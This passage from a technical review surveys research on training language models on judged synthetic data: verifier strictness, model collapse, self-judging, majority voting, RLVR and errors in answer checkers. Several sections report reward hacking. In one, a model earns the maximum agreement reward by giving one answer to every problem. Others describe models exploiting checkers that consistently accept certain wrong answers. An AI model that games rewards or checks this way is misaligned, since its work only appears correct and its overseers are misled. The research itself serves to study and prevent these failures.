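With filtering, test scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without it, they fluctuated around the starting level. Filtering can therefore keep helping after the first round, but the experiment is a weak test of the theory's main warning. The verifier had the professional summaries and used the same word-overlap score as the final test, so by that score it had no bias to pass on. The unfiltered loop did not collapse either, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering prevented collapse.

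### How strict the verifier should be

In October 2026, Sheen and Zhou analysed a version of the regression problem with random inputs, where filtering can change the mix of questions that remain. Their verifier has no bias and accepts any answer within a set threshold of the true value, so they can study strictness separately from bias.

Checking helps only if the generator's answers vary enough compared with the verifier's threshold. Suppose the true answer to a question is 12, the model predicts 10, and the verifier accepts anything within 0.5 of the truth. If the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, about 12% of the answers fall between 11.5 and 12.5, and training on them corrects the model. If the standard deviation is 0.2, almost none do, and the questions left are mostly those the model already answers well. Sheen and Zhou prove that the model's error stays near its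 original level when the noise is smaller than the threshold, as in the second case. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that a generator did not improve when they fine-tuned it on its own correct greedy answers. If the developer updates all the model's weights, a threshold well below even this small noise can still reduce the error, but this requires far more candidates because so few answers pass.

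Too much noise is also harmful. With a standard deviation of 20, only about 2% of the answers in this example would pass, which leaves less data to train on. The best amount lies in between. Sheen and Zhou compare the noise level to a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

For repeated rounds, they prove that if the threshold is small enough compared with the noise, each round multiplies the initial squared error by at most:

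(2/9) × (threshold/noise)⁴

Halving the threshold cuts this factor to a sixteenth. Some sampling error remains no matter how many rounds the developer runs, unless each round uses more data than the last. Progress is slow when the threshold is large compared with the noise, because the minimum number of rounds needed to reduce the error by a given proportion grows with the square of the ratio of threshold to noise.

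These results for repeated rounds assume that the developer updates every weight. Developers often save computation by updating only some weights and freezing the rest. Sheen and Zhou show, for a single round, that tightening the threshold in this case can help at first and hurt later. The frozen weights keep their errors, and beyond a certain point a stricter filter mostly reduces the number of training examples.

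Sheen and Zhou also tested one round of filtering on a task where the model predicts how similar people would rate two sentences, from zero to five. They tried 11 thresholds between 0.04 and 3.8, and an intermediate one gave the lowest error whether they updated all the weights or half of them. They used human ratings as the true answers and note that noise in those ratings may have affected the result.

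### Filters trained to converge

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, try to train a filter that moves each new estimate closer to the truth. The filter is a small neural network that gives each synthetic example a weight. Training penalises the network for misclassifying examples labelled good or bad. It also penalises the network if the estimate from the weighted examples is not sufficiently closer to a reference estimate than the previous estimate was.

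They prove that if the filter's correction is always strong enough, the chance of an error above any given size goes to zero. They present this as a solution that works even with a constant number of samples per round. But the proof assumes that sampling noise shrinks to zero, which normally requires a growing number of samples. With a constant number, some fluctuation would remain, as in Yi and colleagues' theorem.

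According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, the sample can grow more slowly if the loop includes a filter. Without one, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds, because the errors from every round add up. With a filter, later rounds shrink the errors from earlier ones, so any steady rate of growth is enough.

The final result is still only as good as the reference estimate. Han and colleagues tested the filter on normal distributions with up to 25 dimensions. It kept the estimates near the truth, but training it required knowing the true average, because they labelled the 70% of points closest to that average as good. They acknowledge that the method depends on a high-quality reference and on knowing what type of distribution the data follow.

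### Adding answers from outside

A filter can't supply a correct answer that the generator never produces. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, solve this by adding a weak outside source of answers. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to every prompt, and a perfect quality check keeps a correct one if there is one.
2. An outside labeller, such as a person, answers the prompts that the model failed.
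3. The developer adds the checked answers and the labeller's answers to the accumulated data and trains the next model.

The labeller can be wrong most of the time, as long as at least a fraction β (beta) of its answers are right. Nobody has to identify the right answers when they arrive. If the next model repeats one, it passes the quality check and enters the data again in later rounds. The labeller's wrong answers also stay in the data, but the developer limits their total weight in each round, so the checked answers gradually outweigh them.

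The method resembles boosting, which builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones by focusing on the examples that earlier ones misclassified. If the labeller is right 10% of the time, the share of prompts on which the model rarely succeeds falls by at least a tenth per round, to at most 35% after ten rounds and 4% after thirty.

Amin and colleagues prove that the final model answers almost every prompt correctly. For 10,000 prompts and a labeller who is right 10% of the time, their theorem guarantees at least a 98% chance of 95% accuracy after 58 rounds. Each round uses 174 attempts at each prompt, which makes about 100 million generated answers in total. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a real loop might need far fewer.

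The loop converges to correct answers because the quality check is unbiased. If the check accepted a wrong answer to some prompt, the loop would reinforce that answer just as it does correct ones. The theorem also measures accuracy on the same prompts the model trains on, and assumes the model reproduces the proportions of its training data exactly. It therefore doesn't show how well the model would answer new questions.

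The labeller is also less weak than it sounds, because it must get at least a fraction β right in any set of prompts, including the hardest ones left over from earlier rounds. Taken literally, this requires it to answer correctly even when only one prompt remains. A labeller that can answer only the easiest 10% of the original prompts doesn't qualify, and the loop could stall once those prompts were solved. Sending people the prompts that the model keeps failing still makes sense, since Amin and colleagues found in experiments that concentrating labelling on the most challenging examples improved performance.

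### Correcting output instead of rejecting it

Developers can also repair flawed output before training on it. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) proves that an ideal correction function makes the training loop exponentially more stable and reduces unwanted variance.

The experiments used an imperfect corrector on a model that generated human movements. The corrector, a model based on a physics simulator, imitated the generated movements and so replaced impossible ones with ones a body could perform. Repeated retraining on corrected movements produced better results than retraining on uncorrected ones, and it avoided collapse even with a high ratio of synthetic to real data.

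Correction can also preserve rare types of example that a filter would make even rarer. If the generator is bad at cartwheels, a corrector could make a poor cartwheel passable so that it stays in the dataset.

A corrector can be biased too. A physics simulator can make a movement physically possible but still unnatural, and if it makes every walk slightly stiff, repeated training could teach the model to generate stiff walks. Correction is also harder to automate than judging, because the corrector has to produce a better version. It therefore loses much of the advantage of judging, which is easier than producing, except in fields such as physics where people have already written down the rules.

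## Models that judge their own output

In the loop that Yi and colleagues analysed, the verifier stayed fixed while the model moved towards it. When a model judges its own output, each round of training changes the judge along with the generator, so the model has no fixed verifier to move towards. It also has no outside source of facts.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask why self-training should ever help. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information the model doesn't already hold. They answer that a model may hold knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Self-training could let the model use this knowledge with less computation, without adding to it.

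### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves probability onto the answers a model already rates most highly. The rating can be the model's written judgment of its own answer or a measure of its confidence. Their theorems use the simplest measure, the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

The most probable whole answer can be hard to find because a language model writes one token at a time. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Three equally likely endings can follow A, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 20%. One ending follows B 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it starts with A and misses the 36% answer. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding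 the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case.

Sharpening does this search in advance. The developer samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability and fine-tunes the model on it. After training, the model can produce in one attempt an answer that previously took many. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding finds the best-rated answer once that answer's probability exceeds one half, so training doesn't have to raise the probability all the way to one.

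The number of samples a developer needs depends on how often the original model produces that answer. If it appears once in 1,000 samples, a developer needs about 1,000 samples to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs more samples in a similar way as the answer gets rarer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own high-probability answers, can sometimes avoid this increase by deliberately exploring answers that the original model rarely gives.

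Their version of reinforcement learning in effect raises each answer's probability to a power, whether or not the answer is correct, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Cubing them gives about 52%, 35% and 13%, and raising them to the eleventh power gives about 81%, 19% and less than 1%.

The theorems therefore guarantee that a model will learn to give the answer it already considers most probable, but only experiments can show whether that answer tends to be right. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable. This often beat greedy decoding. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small model Phi3.5-Mini tended to assign higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. Fine-tuning some of the models on their selected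 answers also improved them. But in Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment, the generator's probabilities did not help to choose among 50 candidates, so whether more probable answers are better depends on the task.

A fully sharpened model gives the same answer almost every time. This is harmless on a maths problem with one solution. But in a model meant to reproduce the variety of an encyclopedia, it would be an extreme form of what Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse, the loss of rare cases.

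### Scores, comparisons and votes

In self-scoring, a model scores each of its own answers. Models tend to score themselves generously. When Song and colleagues asked for scores out of ten, every model gave ten more often than any other score. A cut-off can remove low-scoring answers, but it can't rank the many that share the top score.

Comparing answers in pairs forces the model to choose, and its choice may depend on the order of the answers. Song and colleagues found only a mild effect, with models giving the first answer a 56% chance of winning on average.

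Majority voting, which treats the model's most common answer as correct, requires no explicit judgement. It works for final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, but not for essays, because no two sampled essays would be the same.

Voting can pick the wrong answer when many of a model's answers contain the same error. Suppose 40% of its answers to a question are the same wrong answer, 35% are right and the remaining 25% are wrong in different ways. With enough samples, the most common wrong answer wins. A developer who keeps only the answers that match the vote lowers the accuracy of the data for that question from 35% to zero.

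Retraining then reinforces the error. If each round doubles the odds of the winning answer, the wrong answer's share rises from 40% to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over four rounds. The right answer's share falls from 35% to 25%, 16%, 9% and 5%. Agreement rises in every round, so a developer without an answer key would think training was going well.

When the sample is small, early chance results can determine which answer the loop reinforces. With 32 samples, for example, the right answer would still win the first vote about a third of the time.

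### Why the gains run out

Song and colleagues repeated self-judging and retraining on school maths problems, using four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote a short justification and a verdict for every answer. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in all four sizes. They also tried multiple-choice judging on the smallest model, and the gap fell almost to zero after one round. They found the same pattern on MATH.

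They attribute the faster saturation to how each method changes the answers. Justified verdicts raised accuracy slightly on most questions, while multiple choice pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100% in one round. Once the answers to a question are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, further filtering has little effect.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Over the rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the model solved more problems when given a few attempts but fewer when given many.

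A loop that reinforces the majority answer can produce this pattern. Suppose that, on 60 of 100 questions, a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 35% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 35% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Training continues until the model always gives whichever answer was originally more common.

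| Attempts per question | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 60% |
| 2 | 62% | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% |

Performance improves at one attempt but declines at ten. Song and colleagues suggest a similar cause for their own results: the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so converged on wrong ones. The loss at ten attempts matters for later training because an external verifier can select only from the answers that the generator still produces.

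### Rewarding agreement

Shafayat and colleagues tested majority voting over much longer training runs. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a reward for each one and becomes more likely to write the kind that received higher rewards. In each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer received a reward of one if it matched the majority answer to that problem and zero otherwise. The majority answers came from the current model, so they changed as it learned.

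They trained separate models on three problem sets and tested them on other competition problems. At its peak, each model was about twice as accurate as the original. Voting did about as well as training with the correct answers on two of the sets, 12,000 MATH problems and 919 problems from past American competitions. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, voting reached about 75% of the performance that training with the correct answers eventually achieved.

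Accuracy began to fall after roughly 400 to 600 steps on DAPO and later collapsed. The same thing happened on the MATH problems after more than two passes through the data. At the point of collapse, the reward rose sharply and the model's output suddenly moved far from the original model's. Shafayat and colleagues read the answers and found strings of nearly random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

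This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. If a model answers "7" to every problem, its answers always agree, so it earns the maximum reward. In the 40% and 35% example, voting went wrong on one question, but here the model had learned a strategy that earned the reward on every question without doing any mathematics.

Accuracy did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the test problems themselves, without the answers. One of these test sets had only 30 problems, and the model soon settled on one answer to each. The size of an update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the average for that problem, so when all 32 sampled answers agree, every reward equals the average and training on that problem stops. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the sampled answers still disagree, so training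 continues to push the model towards giving the same answer to every problem. Training on the test problems brought only a limited gain over a vote among the original model's answers.

They also tried three remedies on DAPO:

- **Early stopping:** They set aside 1% of the problems with correct answers and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same time.
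- **Fixed labels:** The original model voted once on every problem, and those votes served as the answer key throughout. Training was much more stable and about as effective.
- **Easier problems:** They trained on the easiest third, which delayed reward hacking even over three passes. Performance was comparable to training on all of DAPO with the correct answers.

The second remedy shows that much of the damage came from letting the judge change. With fixed labels, a model can't raise its reward by giving the same answer to every problem, although it still learns any errors in the original votes. The third remedy doesn't require correct answers either, because it also worked when problems were chosen by how strongly the samples agreed. The vote is probably right most often on problems with strong agreement.

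All of these results come from one model that was already strong in mathematics. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports the same early success and later collapse in reinforcement learning where the model generates its own rewards. It also finds that small datasets prevent the collapse and that incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning. A wrong label may therefore do less damage than its effect on a single question suggests, perhaps because training also reinforces useful ways of reasoning.

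### Can confidence prevent collapse?

In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that errors grow exponentially in recursive training without enough real data. They then prove that a model can prevent collapse by filtering its output with its own confidence scores, even if all the training data are synthetic. They bound the error for finite samples and derive conditions under which repeated training of language models stays stable.

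Stability is a weaker claim than improvement, and it doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. A confidence filter still has to favour outputs that are good by the chosen measure, and it will keep the worst outputs if the model is most confident about those.

In the first section's normal distribution example, filtering shrinks the variance faster but keeps the mean more stable, so whether it helps depends on the measure. Suppose the developer keeps only the current model's most probable values, those within one standard deviation of its mean, and fits the next model to 100 of them. Each round multiplies the variance by about 0.29, so about 2.5% remains after three rounds, compared with 97% without the filter. But the mean barely moves, because the values in each new sample are so close together. The filtered rounds add only about 0.004 times the original variance to the mean's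 expected squared error, whereas unfiltered rounds eventually add about the full original variance.

In this example, filtering by confidence therefore prevents a large error in the average but loses rare cases within a few rounds, so whether it prevents or causes collapse depends on which of these defines collapse.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points to another risk. Researchers have long known that models become overconfident when they train on their own guesses, because training strengthens a wrong guess as readily as a right one. If confidence rises on right and wrong answers alike, it becomes less useful for filtering the model's output.

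The same paper describes a method by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues that uses confidence in almost the opposite way. During training, it ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence. Models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times more synthetic data before they collapsed. The two methods may suit different problems. Keeping confident answers can remove garbled output, while ignoring confident tokens stops training from reinforcing what the model already does most often.

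### Code models that review their own programs

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared self-judging with external checks over five rounds of training. They used four small code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one on 5,000 of its own programs per round.

One external check accepted programs that Python could compile, and another rejected short or repetitive ones. For self-judging, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept either the quarter most predictable to it or the quarter it rated most strongly as good rather than bad. The table shows the share of problems solved on two programming benchmarks. For each model, it includes the external check and the self-check that did best on HumanEval+.

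| Model and benchmark | Before training | No filter | External check | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2% | 17.2% | 9.8% | 6.6% |
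| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2% | 8.2% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8% | 21.4% | 9.0% | 17.5% |

Every model ended up far below its starting point, whatever the filter. Self-checks did best on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, but on MBPP+ two models did best with no filter. Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that stable training requires external verification, but the table doesn't show this, since their external checks also failed to prevent the decline. Those checks were weak, though, because a program can compile without solving the problem.

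There is better evidence that self-checks stop filtering out bad output. In the clearest case, Qwen2.5-Coder's ratings of its own programs rose while the share of benchmark problems it solved fell. In the fifth round, only 32% of the programs it accepted would run, about the same as the 33% in the loop without a filter. With the compile check, 90% ran.

Song, Cai and Zhao prove that a self-check has no effect once the model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write. The theorem follows almost directly from assuming equal scores, and it doesn't show that training must produce them.

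They also prove when a model can safely replace human reviewers. Suppose the model's chance of accepting any program never differs from theirs by more than two percentage points. If the human reviewers would accept at least 40% of the output, the resulting training distribution differs by at most 5% from the one they would have produced. If they would accept only 5%, the difference could reach 40%. A model that judges its own output therefore has to match human judgement most closely when that output is worst.

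### Judges that favour their own style

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) and others cited by Song, Cai and Zhao found that language models used as judges can favour text that resembles their own. How this bias affects training depends on how the developer uses the judge's scores.

If a model adds the same bonus to the score of every text it wrote, the ranking of those texts doesn't change. Keeping the top quarter of them selects the same texts as before, but a fixed pass mark becomes easier to reach. The bonus also gives the model's texts an advantage when they compete with human texts. Suppose the two are equally good, half the candidates come from each source, and whole marks from one to ten are equally common without the bonus. With a pass mark of eight, 30% of each group would pass. A one-mark bonus raises the model's pass rate to 40%, so the human share of the accepted data falls from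 50% to 43%.

A bonus for typical text can do more damage because it also changes how the judge ranks answers. The judge then prefers the model's most predictable answers, and retraining on them makes later answers even more predictable.

Combining judgements from different methods can remove some errors, as it did for the largest Qwen-2 model that Song and colleagues tested. They found that the methods' verdicts were only weakly correlated, so one method can catch errors that another misses. But for the smallest Qwen-2 model, where only multiple choice worked well, combining all three methods worked slightly worse than multiple choice alone.

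These combinations question one model in several ways. Using different models would bring in different knowledge, but Davidson and colleagues found that even leading models from rival companies often make the same factual errors. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of wrong answers get past all three. If all three accept the same 10% of wrong answers and their other mistakes are independent, about 10% get through, and adding more judges that accept those same answers can't bring the rate below 10%.

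### Letting some outside information in

Several recent methods let a model judge its own output but give it information it lacks as a generator. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use one copy of a model as a critic and show it the reference solution to a problem. They then train a verifier to imitate that critic without seeing the solution. Training the generator with the verifier's feedback made the generator's first answers more accurate, even when no verifier was available afterwards. The method depends on reference solutions, so the improvement doesn't come from the model alone.

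In self-play, a program can supply outside information. Shafayat and colleagues describe work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which a language model invents coding problems of suitable difficulty, solves them and trains on the results. A code executor validates the solutions, so the model can't earn a reward just by agreeing with itself.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) compares closed self-training with independent checking on a task where a system had to recover the hidden mechanism behind a set of data. With closed self-training, the system stayed consistent with its own evidence but hardly improved on outside tests. Independent checks of randomly chosen cases helped, and the system recovered the mechanism sooner when it could choose which cases to check.

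## Automatic checks and learned reward models under training pressure

Mathematics and code are the strongest case for training on judged synthetic data, because a program can often do the judging. Besides answer keys, developers can use unit tests, which check whether code gives the expected results on chosen inputs, and proof checkers such as Lean, which confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps. Unlike a model that judges itself, these checks stay the same during training. They can still become less accurate as the model's answers change, so a check that rarely errs on one model's answers can err often on its successor's.

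### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues used an answer key to teach a model to reason in writing. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the reasoning that led to right answers. For the questions GPT-J got wrong, they revealed the answer and asked for reasoning that would reach it, so that the model could also learn from questions it couldn't yet solve. They fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept, and repeated the process using the new model to generate the reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy reached 72.5%. The same model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning got 60%, and GPT-3, about 30 times larger, got 73%.

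STaR is rejection sampling with an answer key. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works like the training in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, except that a program, not a majority vote, determines whether each answer's reward is one or zero. The usual algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the program also accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted answers get +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong one as strongly as the right ones.

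Rejection sampling discards the answers that fail, whereas RLVR trains the model to avoid them. RLVR also updates the model after every batch, so the check always runs on the newest model's output. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), traces the name RLVR to the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers first applied RLVR directly to a base model, with no worked examples. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To build R1 itself, they used both methods:

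1. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions.
2. They trained it with RLVR on mathematics, code and logic.
3. They sampled many solutions from the result and kept about 600,000, discarding wrong answers and messy text.
4. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model on all 800,000.
5. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning, with programs checking the reasoning tasks and learned reward models scoring helpfulness and harmlessness.

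Steps 3 and 4 are the generate, judge and retrain loop on a large scale. For some problems a language model compared the solution with the reference answer, so not all the judging was strictly automatic. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because of the risk of reward hacking.

By 2026, most open reasoning models relied on RLVR, according to Gupta and Joshi. Developers have also extended it to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where a language model grades each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. These tasks lack the answer keys and tests that made RLVR strong in its original uses.

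### What a check certifies

An answer key checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guesses is right a fifth of the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 questions out of 100 and guesses on the rest. Then 52 answers match the key, 12 of them by luck, so 23% of the reasoning added to the training set is unsound.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program's rules cover 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a computer to work out exactly which features decided each case, so every explanation can be scored exactly. A check that looked only at the decision did no better than chance at picking the better of two explanations. It also stopped being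 useful for training almost at once, because nearly every answer already contained the right decision. All the answers in a group therefore earned the same reward, and 137 of 150 training steps had no effect. With this check, the explanations' exact score went from 0.73 to 0.71, whereas training on the exact score itself raised it to an average of 0.87.

Answer checkers make mistakes even about final answers. A program that compares text may treat 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. Different kinds of judge err in different directions, as three of the measurements they collected show. The last column gives the share of accepted answers that would be correct if half of the candidate answers were correct.

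| Verifier | False accepts | False rejects | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 71% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on answers with planted errors | 2.0% | 39.2% | 97% |

Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three standard tests per exercise. These tests accept 15.3% of one base model's programs that a much larger set of tests rejects.

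Tests from real software projects can both reject correct fixes and accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real projects, in which a model's fix must pass the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, its sample was likely to contain many false rejects and provides little evidence about false accepts. Rajan (2026), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, looked for false accepts in a separate audit. For 28.5% of the sampled problems, Rajan found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

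SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, so these flaws distort scores but don't by themselves damage a model. But training environments for coding agents rely on the same kind of tests. In R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, Rajan found that at least 25% of the audited tasks accept a wrong fix. Language models can't easily fix this by writing better tests, because 61.9% of the repair tests they wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

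Formal proofs leave the least room for error, but Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the problem into that statement. If the translator adds a condition that no number can meet, such as being both above ten and below five, the theorem is true because it applies to no numbers, and its proof shows nothing about the original problem. An audit of five formal benchmarks reported 4,833 possible flaws and confirmed 398 of them mechanically. They included statements with impossible conditions and statements that nobody could prove. When a system automatically translated answers into Lean and then proved them, 84.5% of the answers it certified were correct.

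### When errors only slow training

How much such mistakes matter depends heavily on whether they are random. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a check that errs at random, meaning that an answer's chance of acceptance depends only on whether it is right or wrong. They define J as the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. If a check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. They prove, for a simplified model of GRPO, that accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and falls towards zero if J is negative. As long as J is positive, its size affects the speed of learning but not the final accuracy.

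This condition is less strict than the breakdown point in Feng and colleagues' theory, which also depends on how often the generator is wrong. The difference arises because the check is applied repeatedly. If a model is right 20% of the time, one round of filtering with the check above leaves most of the accepted answers wrong, but a second round raises the odds of a right answer to 9:4. As with filtering, a model that never gives a right answer learns nothing.

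False rejects slow the last stage of training in this theory. Cutting a small remaining error rate to a hundredth of its value takes about ten times as many steps as the model has already had if the check is perfect, and about a hundred times as many if there are some false rejects. When almost every answer is right, a rare wrong answer stands out sharply from its group under a perfect check, but false rejects make it stand out less.

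Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python and flipped rewards at random. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But within their fixed budget, noise also lowered the final score. With J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most reward errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors.

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate marking errors is *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP exercises and tested it on 90 others with correct marking. During training, they sometimes reversed the results for a whole group of answers to one exercise. The average final score stayed within 1 point of error-free training when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about 2 points at 30%. It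 dropped substantially at 40%.

This is largely because reversing every mark in a group exactly reverses its training signal. If 20% of groups are reversed, they cancel the signal from another 20%, leaving 60% of the original on average. Errors in individual answers' marks do more damage because they scramble the ranking within a group. Qwen3 8B ended at 0.863 when 10% of individual programs were flipped and 0.852 when 10% of individual test results were flipped, compared with 0.883 when 10% of whole groups were reversed and 0.884 with no errors.

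These results support a narrower claim than the title suggests. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model was given an exercise, so no wrong program was reliably accepted, and they say they did not test persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a language model as judge, the judge's quality mattered a great deal. The peak score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters but 0.704 with one of 4 billion. Under the smaller judge, the measured reward kept rising while the true score fell.

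Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of questions and found that a Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, although J was still positive.

Training with a perfect check can still reduce the variety of a model's correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by three valid methods, using them 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 40%. Rejection sampling removes the errors and leaves the methods in the ratio 3:2:1. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, GRPO instead converges on whichever correct method was most common at the start. Every answer becomes right, but the model loses its less common solutions, which is early collapse in Shumailov and colleagues' sense.

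### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

A check that always accepts a particular wrong answer behaves very differently from one that errs at random. Suppose a model is right half the time, gives one particular wrong answer 10% of the time and gives various other wrong answers the remaining 40% of the time. The check accepts 90% of right answers, always accepts the particular wrong one and rejects everything else. At first it accepts only a fifth of all wrong answers, so J is 0.7, which looks excellent. The table shows what happens if developers repeatedly filter the model's samples and train the model to copy those that pass.

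| Rounds of filtering | Right answers | The accepted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 82% | 18% |
| 10 | 64% | 36% |
| 20 | 38% | 62% |
| 30 | 17% | 83% |

After the first round, the only wrong answer left is the one the check always accepts. The false-accept rate rises from 20% to 100%, and J becomes negative. The theory of random errors still gives the right direction at each moment, but J measured before training no longer predicts the outcome.

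In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors of this kind to a perfect checker for sums with decimals. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when the checker made no errors. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English also mostly delayed learning, because the models found ways to avoid the rejections and then learned the arithmetic.

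Consistently accepting certain kinds of wrong answer did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the models stopped improving. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with correct marking, 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another. The first word tended to appear in ordinary, mostly correct working, while the second appeared with a style of answer that ruined the arithmetic.

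Egashira and colleagues found that two quantities largely explained these outcomes: how often the model already produces the rewarded pattern, and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. A common pattern that accompanies bad answers leads to collapse, while one that accompanies good answers leads to a plateau. A rare pattern that accompanies bad answers tends to die out before it has much effect.

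The total number of errors a checker makes is a poor guide to how accurate the trained model will be. Egashira and colleagues changed a checker that accepted close answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the correct answer. This removed half the region of false accepts, but the models, especially OLMo3-7B, ended up less accurate than with the original checker. One-sided errors steadily push the model away from the correct answer, which two-sided errors leave in the middle of the accepted range.

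Arunkumar and colleagues found the same asymmetry between generous and strict checks when they trained their model to explain access decisions. One generous check did not penalize irrelevant reasons. It gave a score of 0.94 at the end of training, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. A check that was missing one of the program's rules gave scores that were far too low, but it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. The model trained with it ended at 0.88 and 0.84 in two runs, about as well as with exact scoring.

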